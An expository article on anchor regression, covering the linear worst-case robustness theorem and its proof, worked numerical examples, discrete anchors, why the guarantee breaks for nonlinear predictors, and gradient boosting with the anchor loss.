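# Anchor regression beyond linear models: kernel, boosted, distributional and neural-network versions and their guarantees

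## Linear anchor regression and its robustness theorem

Anchor regression fits prediction models that have to work on data unlike their training data. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) proposed it for linear models in *Anchor regression*. Unlike ordinary regression, it requires an anchor, which is a variable observed in training that influences the other variables but is not influenced by any of them. The anchor can be a hospital, a time period or a laboratory batch. How a model's errors vary with the anchor in training shows how large those errors could become if the anchor's influence grew stronger.

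Ordinary regression minimises the average error over the distribution that produced the training data, but the model is often applied to data from a different one. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the example of having data from ten countries, each called an environment, and making predictions for all the others. A natural goal is then a small worst-case risk, which is the largest expected squared error over a stated set of test distributions.

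The best linear predictor depends heavily on the set of distributions. If the set contains only the training distribution, the best predictor is ordinary least squares. If it contains every environment that leaves the outcome's own equation unchanged, however much the covariates change, the best predictor uses the causal coefficients, as Bühlmann explains. The causal predictor is safe under such changes but often mediocre on ordinary data, because it ignores useful correlations that are not causal. Real shifts are usually limited, and anchor regression is meant for these intermediate cases.

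Later versions of anchor regression build on the linear case. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, points out that the same training loss can be used with a nonlinear model such as boosted trees or a neural network, but that the robustness guarantee then needs a separate analysis. It therefore matters exactly what the linear theorem guarantees and which assumptions its proof uses.

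### Structural causal models, anchors and instruments

A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. Unlike a description of correlations, it also determines the effect of an intervention. An intervention changes one equation and leaves the others as they were, and its effect propagates through them.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the setting with genes. The covariate $X$ and the outcome $Y$ are the activities of two genes. A third, unmeasured gene $H$ regulates both, so it is a hidden confounder that makes $X$ and $Y$ move together even if $X$ has no effect on $Y$. The anchor $A$ records which experimental batch a measurement came from, and batches may differ in the activity of any of the three genes.

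In general there are $d$ covariates, one outcome, some number of hidden variables and $q$ anchors, and the linear model is

$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ H \end{pmatrix} = B \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ H \end{pmatrix} + MA + \varepsilon .$$

The matrix $B$ holds the effects of $X$, $Y$ and $H$ on one another, $M$ holds the effects of the anchors on them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero. All variables have mean zero, which in practice means centring the data first. The only condition on $B$ is that $\mathrm{Id} - B$ has an inverse, so that the equations have exactly one solution,

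$$(X, Y, H)^\top = (\mathrm{Id} - B)^{-1}(\varepsilon + MA).$$

The model class therefore allows feedback loops between variables. Even with one covariate, one hidden variable and one anchor, it contains 512 different causal graphs.

An instrumental variable, long used in economics, affects the outcome only through the covariates and is unrelated to the hidden causes. Given enough instruments, two-stage least squares recovers the causal coefficients despite the confounding. It regresses $X$ on the instruments, then regresses $Y$ on the fitted values. An anchor need not satisfy either condition, since $M$ may contain direct effects on $Y$ and on $H$. Without these conditions, the data do not in general identify the causal coefficients, but the guarantee about prediction still holds.

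### The anchor loss

Let $P_A Z$ denote the best linear prediction of $Z$ from the anchors. Applied to the residual $Y - X^\top b$, the observed outcome minus the model's prediction, it splits the residual into a part that a linear function of the anchors explains and a part that it does not. The anchor loss weights the two parts differently:

$$L_\gamma(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b))^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y - X^\top b))^2\big].$$

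The two parts are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the mean squared error, and the loss equals

$$L_\gamma(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big] + (\gamma - 1)\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y - X^\top b))^2\big].$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the penalty disappears and the minimiser is ordinary least squares. At $\gamma = 0$ only the unexplained part remains, which is equivalent to regressing the anchors out of both $X$ and $Y$ before fitting, the usual way to adjust for a nuisance variable. As $\gamma \to \infty$ the explained part dominates, and the minimiser converges to two-stage least squares with the anchors as instruments, if that solution is unique.

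With fewer anchors than covariates, there are typically many coefficient vectors that bring the explained part to zero, and the limit is the one with the smallest training error. At that limit, the average residual does not change with the anchor, a property called residual-mean invariance. When anchors outnumber covariates and some act directly on the outcome, there may be no coefficient vector that brings the explained part to zero. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a testable rank condition on the covariances of $A$ with $X$ and $Y$ that determines whether such a vector exists.

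Computation is easy. For $n$ observations, let $\mathbf{A}$ be the matrix with one row of anchor values per observation, and $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ likewise. The projection matrix $\Pi_{\mathbf{A}} = \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{A}^\top \mathbf{A})^{-1}\mathbf{A}^\top$ replaces any column of $n$ numbers by its linear fit on the anchors. Let $T_\gamma$ be the matrix that multiplies this fitted part of a column by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ and keeps the rest as it is, and apply it to covariates and outcome alike:

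$$T_\gamma = \mathrm{Id} + (\sqrt{\gamma} - 1)\,\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{X}} = T_\gamma \mathbf{X}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{Y}} = T_\gamma \mathbf{Y}.$$

Ordinary least squares of $\tilde{\mathbf{Y}}$ on $\tilde{\mathbf{X}}$ then gives the anchor regression estimate, because $\tilde{\mathbf{Y}} - \tilde{\mathbf{X}}b$ is the original residual vector with its anchor part scaled by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The anchor part is orthogonal to the rest of the residual, so the squared length of $\tilde{\mathbf{Y}} - \tilde{\mathbf{X}}b$ is the sample version of the loss. This works because the prediction $\mathbf{X}b$ is linear in $\mathbf{X}$, so transforming the covariates and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then transforming.

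One can interpret the transformed data as artificially perturbed data. When there are more covariates than observations, one can add an $\ell_1$ penalty and fit a lasso to the transformed data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that the usual p-values and confidence intervals from the transformed regression are not valid. They credit Martin Emil Jakobsen with noticing that the estimators coincide with the k-class estimators that econometricians introduced in the 1950s to estimate causal coefficients.

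### The theorem

A test distribution arises from the training model by an additive shift: a vector $v$, independent of the noise, takes the place of $MA$, while $B$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon$ stay the same. Write $\mathbb{E}_v$ for expectations under that distribution. The theorem concerns the set

$$C^\gamma = \{\, v : \mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq \gamma\, M\, \mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\, M^\top \,\},$$

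where $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left side is positive semidefinite. In words, the second moment of the shift is in every direction at most $\gamma$ times the second moment of the shifts that the anchors caused in training. For $\gamma = 4$ the set allows shifts up to twice the typical training size, since second moments grow with the square. For every $b$, and not just for the minimiser,

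$$\sup_{v \in C^\gamma} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big] = L_\gamma(b).$$

Minimising the anchor loss therefore minimises the worst-case risk over $C^\gamma$. The worst-case risk involves distributions that nobody has sampled, but computing the anchor loss requires only training data on $X$, $Y$ and $A$, without knowing $B$, $M$ or $H$. The anchor can be missing at test time.

The proof has three steps. The version here follows Londschien's, which is short and covers random shifts as well as fixed ones.

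1. **The residual is linear in the shift.** Solving the structural equations under a shift $v$ gives $Y - X^\top b = w_b^\top(\varepsilon + v)$, where $w_b^\top = (-b^\top, 1, 0)(\mathrm{Id} - B)^{-1}$ is a row of numbers that depends on $b$ but not on $v$.

2. **The risk depends on the shift only through its second moment.** Square the residual and take expectations. The cross term vanishes because $v$ is independent of the mean-zero noise, which leaves
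$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(w_b^\top \varepsilon)^2\big] + w_b^\top\, \mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\, w_b .$$
For $v$ in $C^\gamma$ the last term is at most $\gamma\, w_b^\top M\, \mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\, M^\top w_b$.

3. **The projection onto the anchors reveals that term in the training data.** In training the residual is $w_b^\top \varepsilon + w_b^\top MA$. The anchors explain none of the first part and all of the second, so $P_A(Y - X^\top b) = w_b^\top MA$, with mean square $w_b^\top M\, \mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\, M^\top w_b$. What remains is $w_b^\top \varepsilon$, whose mean square is the first term in step 2. Put together, the bound is exactly $L_\gamma(b)$.

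The bound is also attained. With $K = \gamma M\, \mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\, M^\top$, the fixed shift $v = K w_b / \sqrt{w_b^\top K w_b}$ lies in $C^\gamma$ and produces a risk of exactly $L_\gamma(b)$. (If the denominator is zero, no shift in the set has any effect on the residual.)

Step 3 uses the relation between noise and anchor only once, to claim that the anchors explain none of $w_b^\top \varepsilon$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ and $A$ are independent, but Theorem 1 in Londschien's paper needs only that they are uncorrelated, so the noise may be larger in some hospitals than in others. However, the test distributions in the theorem use the noise averaged over all training environments, so a hospital with unusually noisy measurements can have a larger error than the bound even when its shift lies inside $C^\gamma$.

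Every shift in the set lies in the span of $M$, so the guarantee covers only shifts in the directions that the anchors produced in training. If no anchor moved a certain covariate, no value of $\gamma$ protects against a direct shift in it.

The worst-case risk depends on the shift only through its second moment, so the shift's effect can be captured without a recorded anchor. *Causal Regularization* (Kania and Wit, 2022) assumes one unshifted and one shifted data set, where the shift is unobserved and does not act directly on the outcome. The difference between the two risks replaces the anchor penalty, and a suitably weighted combination of the pooled risk and this difference again equals the worst-case risk over shifts up to a chosen multiple of the one present in the data.

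### A worked example

Take one covariate, with $X = A + H$ and $Y = X + H$, where $A$ and $H$ are independent with variance 1. Here $A$ is a valid instrument and the causal coefficient is 1. (Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a similar model with extra noise terms.) The residual is

$$Y - bX = (1 - b)A + (2 - b)H .$$

The anchor explains the first part and the hidden variable causes the second, so the loss is

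$$L_\gamma(b) = (2 - b)^2 + \gamma(1 - b)^2, \qquad \text{with its minimum at} \quad b = \frac{2 + \gamma}{1 + \gamma}.$$

The coefficient slides from 2 at $\gamma = 0$ through 1.5 at $\gamma = 1$ (least squares) and 1.2 at $\gamma = 4$ towards the causal value 1. Now let the test distribution replace $A$ by a shift of strength $s$, meaning second moment $s$; training corresponds to $s = 1$. The risk is $(2 - b)^2 + s(1 - b)^2$:

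| Predictor | $s = 0$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 4$ | $s = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regressed out, $b = 2$ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| Least squares, $b = 1.5$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Anchor regression with $\gamma = 4$, $b = 1.2$ | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Causal, $b = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At strength 4, the anchor solution for $\gamma = 4$ has the smallest risk of any linear predictor, 0.80 against 1.25 for least squares and 1.00 for the causal coefficient. On data like the training data, its risk is higher than that of least squares, 0.68 against 0.50. Least squares has lower risk than the anchor solution up to a strength of about 1.9, and the causal coefficient has lower risk than the anchor solution only beyond 9. The causal coefficient has the same risk at every strength, which makes it safe but a poor choice for moderate shifts.

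Least squares is anchor regression with $\gamma = 1$, so it also minimises the worst-case risk over shifts no larger than those in training.

Suppose now that the anchor acts on the hidden variable: $H = A + U$, $X = H + W$ and $Y = X + H$, with $A$, $U$ and $W$ independent and of variance 1. The causal coefficient is still 1. The residual is $(2 - b)H + (1 - b)W$, so the anchor loss is $(1 + \gamma)(2 - b)^2 + (1 - b)^2$, and its minimiser moves towards 2 as $\gamma$ grows. This is the right direction for prediction under shifts. If a shift of strength $s$ replaces $A$, the causal coefficient has risk $1 + s$, while the coefficient 2 has risk 1 for every $s$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give another example in which the causal coefficient does worse than least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift in the hidden variable. Large $\gamma$ leads to the causal coefficients only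 when the anchors are instruments, and otherwise the causal coefficients may be the wrong target for prediction.

Subject knowledge about plausible shifts can guide the choice of $\gamma$, as can a result for Gaussian data that needs no causal model. If $(X, Y, A)$ is jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the expected squared error given the anchor's value is a random quantity, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that its $\alpha$-quantile equals the anchor loss when $\gamma$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of a $\chi^2$ distribution with one degree of freedom. This holds because the part of the residual explained by the anchor is Gaussian, so its square is a multiple of a $\chi^2$ variable. The 95% quantile corresponds to $\gamma \approx 3.84$, so the choice $\gamma = 4$ above, with Gaussian $A$ and $H$, keeps the error low for all but the most extreme 5% or so of anchor values.

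### Discrete anchors

Often the anchor is just a label: which hospital, which year. One then codes it as a set of 0/1 indicator variables, and the projection takes a simple form, since the best linear prediction from group indicators is the group mean. Let environment $e$ have weight $w_e$, the share of the data that comes from it, and let $\mu_e(b)$ and $\sigma_e^2(b)$ be the mean and variance of the residuals in it. The anchor loss becomes

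$$L_\gamma(b) = \sum_e w_e\, \sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\, \mu_e(b)^2 .$$

The penalty is the weighted sum of squared mean residuals. A model that is right on average in every hospital has zero penalty, even if its errors vary widely within each hospital. If $A$ in the first example above takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, the mean residuals are $\pm(1 - b)$ and the residual variance is $(2 - b)^2$ in both groups, which gives the same loss as before.

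Environments with little data contribute little to the penalty, so the shift set is smaller in their direction. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise weighting all anchor levels equally when group sizes are very uneven. For rare but large shifts, Londschien proposes CVaR anchor regression, which averages the squared mean residuals over only the worst environments.

Londschien shows that small groups cause a second problem. The squared mean of $n_e$ residuals overestimates $\mu_e(b)^2$ by $\sigma_e^2(b)/n_e$ on average, so the penalty also includes a fraction of the ordinary residual variance, and raising $\gamma$ increases the weight on that variance too. With equally weighted groups of $n_e$ observations each, the effective strength cannot exceed roughly $n_e$, so with 30 patients per hospital, even a very large $\gamma$ acts like about 30.

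Two environments make the limit $\gamma \to \infty$ easy to see. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, use a single 0/1 indicator, centred to mean zero, for two data sets of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ with $n = n_1 + n_2$. The squared length of the projected residual vector is then

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n}\,(\bar r_2 - \bar r_1)^2,$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ are the mean residuals in the two environments. As $\gamma \to \infty$, anchor regression becomes least squares under the constraint $\bar r_1 = \bar r_2$. Writing $\tilde D$ for the centred indicator, the solution is

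$$\hat b_\infty = \hat b_{\mathrm{OLS}} + (\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top \tilde D\; \frac{\tilde D^\top(\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}\hat b_{\mathrm{OLS}})}{\tilde D^\top \mathbf{X}(\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top \tilde D},$$

the least squares estimate plus the correction that makes the two means equal at the least cost in training error.

The constraint is one equation, regardless of the number of covariates. Berarducci and colleagues simulate a system in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, so the causal coefficients are $(1, 0)$. One environment shifts $X_1$ and the other shifts $X_2$. The causal coefficients satisfy the constraint, but so does every other point on a line, and least squares picks a different point on that line because $X_2$ helps predict $Y$ even though it is an effect of $Y$. Anchor regression therefore does not recover the causal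 coefficients here, even at infinite $\gamma$. Its guarantee here covers arbitrarily large shifts only in the direction of the difference between the two environments' average shifts, and a shift of $X_1$ alone is not in that direction.

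## What fails when the predictor is not linear

One can compute the anchor loss for any predictor, but minimising it need not minimise the worst-case risk when the predictor is nonlinear, because all three steps of the linear proof use linearity.

### The nonlinear anchor model

Bühlmann studies a model in which every effect is linear except that of the covariates on the outcome:

$$
\begin{aligned}
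H &= M_H A + \varepsilon_H, \\
X &= M_X A + B_{XH} H + \varepsilon_X, \\
Y &= f(X) + M_Y A + B_{YH} H + \varepsilon_Y .
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $f$ can have any shape. The anchors may still act directly on the hidden variables and on the outcome. If $M_H$ and $M_Y$ are zero, the anchors are instruments. Let $g$ be any predictor, so that the residual is $Y - g(X)$. The anchor loss keeps its form:

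$$L_\gamma(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - g(X)))^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y - g(X)))^2\big].$$

When the predictor is nonlinear, $P_A$ can be defined in two ways. Bühlmann keeps the best linear prediction from the anchors, while Rothenhäusler and colleagues, in a short passage on nonlinear models, use the conditional mean given the anchors. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) points out that the two are the same in the linear model, because the conditional mean of the residual is then a linear function of the anchors. With a nonlinear predictor they usually differ, except when the anchor is discrete.

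Rothenhäusler and colleagues motivate their nonlinear version by splitting the expected squared error at each anchor value into the residual's variance and squared mean at that value. If the variance is the same at every anchor value, the error differs between anchor values only because of the mean, so penalizing the mean should even out the error. They write that the set of interventions the method protects against is "not as straightforward to describe" as in the linear case. They conjecture, without proof, that the method behaves much like the linear one.

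### Where the proof breaks

Suppose someone sets the anchor to the value $a$ at test time. Solving the equations gives

$$X^a = Ka + U, \qquad Y^a - g(X^a) = d(Ka + U) + La + V, \qquad d = f - g .$$

$K = M_X + B_{XH}M_H$ and $L = M_Y + B_{YH}M_H$ combine the direct and indirect effects of the anchor, and $U = B_{XH}\varepsilon_H + \varepsilon_X$ and $V = B_{YH}\varepsilon_H + \varepsilon_Y$ contain only noise.

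In step 1 of the linear proof, the residual is linear in the shift. When the true function $f$ or the predictor $g$ can be nonlinear, this holds only if their difference $d$ is linear. A curved $g$ that matches $f$ up to a linear term meets this condition, and the rest of the proof then holds for shifts that act through the anchors. Step 1 fails if $f$ is curved and $g$ is linear. Because $f$ is unknown in practice, one cannot check directly whether $d$ is linear.

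**Step 2** says that the risk depends on the shift only through its second moment. In the linear proof the shift and the noise enter the residual as separate terms, and their product averages to zero. Inside a curved $d$ they mix. If there is one covariate and $d(x) = cx^2$, then

$$d(Ka + U) = c\,(Ka)^2 + 2c\,KaU + c\,U^2 .$$

The middle term multiplies the noise by the shift, so a larger shift makes the residual more variable. The first term contributes $a^4$ to the squared residual, so the risk depends on the fourth moment of the shift, which a bound on the second moment does not control.

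In Step 3, the training data identify the shift's contribution because projecting onto the anchors captures all of it and leaves only the noise. With a nonlinear predictor, a linear projection misses any part of the mean residual that is nonlinear in the anchors. The remainder also differs from the residual without a shift, because its variance can change with the anchor. The linear theorem allows noise that differs between environments, but in the linear setting a shift does not alter the noise.

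The conditional mean fixes the first of these problems, but the training data give the mean residual only at the anchor values that occurred. That is enough in the linear model, since a few points determine a linear function everywhere. Londschien's CVaR version also relies on linearity. For discrete anchors and a small enough tail fraction, it protects against exactly the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. In the linear model, the squared mean residual is a convex function of the shift, so it is largest at a corner of the hull, and the corners are scaled training shifts. With a curved $d$, the squared mean residual need not be convex, so it may be larger between the corners than at any of them.

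### What survives as γ grows without limit

In the linear model, very large $\gamma$ keeps more than the average residual constant. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, if $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$ is invertible, $\mathbb{E}[A(Y - X^\top b)] = 0$ holds exactly when the residual has the same distribution under every shift in the span of $M$. The training residual is $w_b^\top(\varepsilon + MA)$, so the condition becomes $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]M^\top w_b = 0$. Invertibility then gives $w_b^\top M = 0$, so the shift drops out of the residual and the risk is constant.

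Bühlmann's result for nonlinear predictors is weaker. It is Proposition 3 in the preprint and 5.1 in the published version. As $\gamma \to \infty$, the population loss forces the residual to be uncorrelated with the anchors, provided some predictor achieves this. So take any $g$ whose residual $r = Y - g(X)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[A\,r] = 0 .$$

If $\mathrm{Cov}(A)$ is positive definite and the mean residual given the anchor is linear, $\mathbb{E}[r \mid A] = \mu + \alpha^\top A$, then the mean residual is the same whatever value one sets the anchor to.

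The proof first shows that $\alpha = 0$. The two conditions on $r$ make its covariance with $A$ zero, and only the conditional mean of $r$ contributes to that covariance, so

$$0 = \mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(A, \mathbb{E}[r \mid A]\big) = \mathrm{Cov}(A)\,\alpha .$$

Since $\mathrm{Cov}(A)$ is invertible, $\alpha$ is zero. Nothing in the system influences the anchor, so setting it to $a$ has the same effect on the other variables as observing $a$. Therefore

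$$\mathbb{E}[Y^a - g(X^a)] = \mathbb{E}[r \mid A = a] = \mu ,$$

and $\mu$ is itself zero because $\mathbb{E}[r] = 0$. This is residual-mean invariance.

The proof never uses the equations of the nonlinear anchor model. It needs only that the anchor has no causes in the system and that the mean residual is linear in it. For a continuous anchor and a nonlinear predictor the second condition typically fails, as Bühlmann notes. He expands the mean residual as

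$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid A] = \mu + \alpha^\top A + A^\top \beta A + \dots$$

and argues that the penalty removes the linear part and leaves the quadratic one. (Strictly, the penalty sets $\alpha$ to zero only when the curved terms are uncorrelated with $A$, as a quadratic term is when $A$ is symmetric around zero.) He expects the approximation to be good when the anchor acts linearly on $X$, $H$ and $Y$ and $f$ is not too far from linear.

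For a discrete anchor the condition holds automatically, however nonlinear $g$ is, because any function of the hospital label is a constant plus a linear function of the hospital indicators. Bühlmann's corollary is that any $g$ satisfying the two conditions has the same mean residual under any setting of the anchor. The model's predictions are therefore correct on average in every hospital, so they remain correct on average if the mix of hospitals changes.

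The corollary is empty if no $g$ satisfies the conditions. Bühlmann gives a broad class of models in which at least one does:

$$Y = f(X) + q(H, \varepsilon_Y), \qquad X = h(A, H, \varepsilon_X),$$

where $A$, $H$ and the noise terms are independent of one another. The anchor is an instrument here, and it may act on the covariates in any way at all. The true function $f$, adjusted by a constant if necessary, leaves the residual $q(H, \varepsilon_Y)$, which is independent of the anchor. So $f$ has an invariant residual distribution, like the limiting solution in the linear model.

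However, the penalty cannot identify $f$. With $m$ groups, the conditions are $m$ equations, one for each group mean, and a flexible class of functions contains many solutions. Minimizing the loss selects the one with the smallest training error, which may use the hidden confounding that $f$ does not.

Residual-mean invariance also leaves most of the error uncontrolled, because the risk at an anchor value is the variance of the residual plus its squared mean, and the result concerns only the mean. A constant mean was enough in the linear model because the shift cannot affect the variance there. The result also describes only predictors whose residuals are uncorrelated with the anchor, so it does not establish what a finite value such as $\gamma = 4$ protects against.

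### A quadratic example

A model with one covariate shows how far the loss and the risk can separate. Let $A$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let $X = A + \varepsilon$ with standard normal $\varepsilon$, and let $Y$ be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. This is a nonlinear anchor model with $f = 0$. Consider the predictors

$$g(X) = b\,(X^2 - 2),$$

where the 2 is the training mean of $X^2$. At the anchor value $a$, the covariate is normal with mean $a$ and variance 1, so $X^2$ has mean $a^2 + 1$ and variance $4a^2 + 2$. The residual therefore has

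$$\text{mean } -b\,(a^2 - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{variance } 1 + b^2(4a^2 + 2).$$

In training, $a^2$ is always 1. The mean residual is zero in both groups, so the penalty vanishes and the anchor loss is $1 + 6b^2$ for every $\gamma$. The residual variance is also the same in both groups, so the training data satisfy the condition behind Rothenhäusler and colleagues' motivation.

Now replace $A$ by a constant shift of size $\sqrt{\gamma}$, which lies inside the linear theorem's set $C^\gamma$. The true risk is

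$$1 + b^2\big[(\gamma - 1)^2 + 4\gamma + 2\big].$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the squared mean and the rest from the variance. Random shifts can increase the risk much more. Let the shift be $+k$ or $-k$ with total probability $\gamma/k^2$, and zero otherwise. Its second moment is $\gamma$, as the linear theorem allows, but its fourth moment is $\gamma k^2$, and the risk is $1 + b^2(\gamma k^2 + 2\gamma + 3)$. The table gives the values for $b = 1$.

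| $\gamma$ | Anchor loss | Risk, constant shift of size $\sqrt{\gamma}$ | Risk, rare shift of size $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 106 |
| 4 | 7 | 28 | 412 |
| 9 | 7 | 103 | 922 |

Letting $k$ grow shows that, for any $b \neq 0$, the risk over random shifts with bounded second moment is unbounded. This holds even at $\gamma = 1$, so ordinary least squares also fails to protect against shifts no larger than those in training.

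In this family the smallest anchor loss is at $b = 0$, which is also the safest choice, so the example breaks the equality between loss and worst-case risk without leading to a bad predictor. A small change does lead to one. Let a hidden variable $H$ take the place of $\varepsilon$, so that $X = A + H$, and let $Y = H^2 - 1 + N$ with $N$ standard normal. (This goes beyond Bühlmann's model, where $H$ acts linearly.) The anchor loss is now

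$$1 + 2(1 - b)^2 + 4b^2,$$

again the same for every $\gamma$, with its minimum at $b = 1/3$. Under a constant shift of size $\sqrt{\gamma}$ the risk is $1 + 2(1 - b)^2 + (\gamma + 1)^2 b^2$. At $\gamma = 9$ the choice $b = 1/3$ has risk 13, whereas always predicting zero has risk 3. Someone who expected large shifts and raised $\gamma$ would get the same predictor as before and no warning.

The example also shows that the corollary for discrete anchors is secure only at anchor values seen in training. Bühlmann describes an intervention on a discrete anchor as a change in the value of its indicator, and says that setting it to 5 would have ten times the effect of an observed 0.5. But the mean residual here is $0$ at the training values $A = \pm 1$, $b$ at $A = 0$ and $-8b$ at $A = 3$, so even a value between the training values is not safe. The corollary relies on a linear function that fits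 the mean residual at the training values but need not fit it elsewhere.

Would a better penalty help? For cases where the mean residual is highly nonlinear, Bühlmann suggests one of the form

$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[h(A)\,(Y - g(X))\big],$$

with a suitable class $\mathcal{H}$ of functions of the anchor. Take the first version of the example, but let $A$ be standard normal. The mean residual $-b(a^2 - 1)$ is now a visible parabola in the training data, yet its covariance with $A$ is zero, so the linear penalty misses it and the loss is $1 + 8b^2$ for every $\gamma$. The function $h(A) = A^2 - 1$ detects it, since the expectation is then $-2b$. With $A = \pm 1$, however, $A^2 - 1$ is always zero, and no function of the anchor can reveal a curve that the training values do not trace.

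Taking $P_A$ to be the conditional mean detects the curve but does not restore the theorem either. For normal $A$, the loss becomes $1 + 6b^2 + 2\gamma b^2$, which pushes $b$ towards zero as $\gamma$ grows. But for $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 9$ the loss is 25, while the risk under a constant shift of size 3 is still 103. The risk grows with $\gamma^2$, whereas the loss grows only linearly in $\gamma$.

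### Four kinds of guarantee

Methods beyond the linear case offer different kinds of assurance, listed here from most to least informative about errors under a shift of limited size.

1. **Finite-strength guarantee.** A proof shows that the method minimises worst-case risk over shifts of bounded size, as the linear theorem does. According to Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, earlier methods inspired by causality had such guarantees only when the relationships among covariates and outcome were linear. They claim the first one for a nonlinear setting, using representation learning methods that come with proofs that the data determine the hidden factors behind the covariates.

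2. **Invariance of the whole residual distribution.** The risk stays constant however large the shift is, in the directions the result covers. The constant may be high, as with the causal coefficient in the first linear example, and the result does not identify the best predictor for a moderate shift.

3. **Residual-mean invariance.** The average residual stays constant when the anchor changes, but the variance and the risk may still grow. For discrete anchors this is secure only at the values seen in training.

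4. **Empirical support only.** The method does better in simulations or on held-out environments, and no theorem covers it. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) is open about this for its boosted trees. The argument there is that tree ensembles predict constant values outside the training range, which keeps them stable, combined with "intuition from the linear case" that evening out residuals across environments helps. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) likewise relies on simulation for a scenario with a nonlinear conditional mean. Bühlmann simulates a discrete anchor with two groups whose indicators triple at test time, and reports results consistent with his simulations for continuous anchors, where the anchor penalty mostly improved predictions. Since the tripled values never occur in training, his corollary does not explain that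 result.

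## Boosted trees trained with the anchor loss

The transformation $T_\gamma$ reduces linear anchor regression to ordinary least squares, but it does not work for decision trees. A tree groups observations by thresholds on the covariates, and $T_\gamma$ mixes the rows of the data, so a threshold on a transformed covariate has no meaning for a new patient. Gradient boosting can still use the anchor loss, because it can handle any loss that depends on the model only through its predictions for the $n$ training observations.

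Gradient boosting builds a predictor as a sum of many small corrections. Each step computes the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the current predictions, which is the direction of change that lowers the loss fastest. A simple regression method, the base learner, then predicts this gradient from the covariates, and the algorithm adds a small fraction of the result to the model. For squared error, the negative gradient is the residual, so each step fits the error left by the previous steps.

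### Bühlmann's algorithm

Bühlmann applied this recipe to the anchor loss in 2018. The objective is $\|W(\mathbf{Y} - f)\|^2$, where $f$ is the vector of predictions and $W$ is the matrix $T_\gamma$ from the linear case.

1. Start with $f = 0$.
2. Compute the pseudo-response $\tilde{\mathbf{Y}} = W^2(\mathbf{Y} - f)$, which is the negative gradient up to a constant factor.
3. Regress $\tilde{\mathbf{Y}}$ on the covariates with the base learner.
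4. Add $\nu$ times the fitted function to $f$, with $\nu = 0.1$ by default.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a stopping rule applies.

Since $\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}$ is a projection, $W^2 = \mathrm{Id} + (\gamma - 1)\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}$. If the anchor is a hospital label, a patient's pseudo-response is their own residual plus $\gamma - 1$ times the mean residual of their hospital. For example, if $\gamma = 7$ and the model underpredicts by 0.5 on average in one hospital, every patient there has 3 added to their residual. The base learner then splits mainly on covariates that distinguish these patients from the others. The anchor is not a covariate in the regression, so it can again be missing at test time.

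Any regression method can serve as the base learner. Bühlmann used random forests, which average many trees, and also a linear model followed by a random forest fitted to its residuals.

Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would eventually reproduce the training outcomes, noise included. Suppose the base learner reproduces a fraction $b$ of some pattern in the pseudo-response. If the anchors explain none of the pattern, each step multiplies that part of the residual by $1 - \nu b$, shrinking it towards zero. The anchor penalty has no effect on a perfect fit, because $W$ is invertible for every $\gamma > 0$ and predictions equal to the outcomes therefore always minimise the anchor loss. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) reports a similar result for a related loss, which gives less weight to patterns that hidden causes probably produced. A flexible learner can eventually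 fit those patterns anyway, so protection against them requires early stopping as well as the loss.

For patterns that the anchors explain, the factor is $1 - \nu\gamma b$. When $\nu\gamma b$ exceeds 2, this part of the residual changes sign at every step and grows, so boosting can diverge. Bühlmann notes that the shrinkage fails for large $\gamma$ but concludes that overfitting will not happen. At his settings, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 7$, the factor is at least 0.3, so the residual still shrinks and the stopping rule matters.

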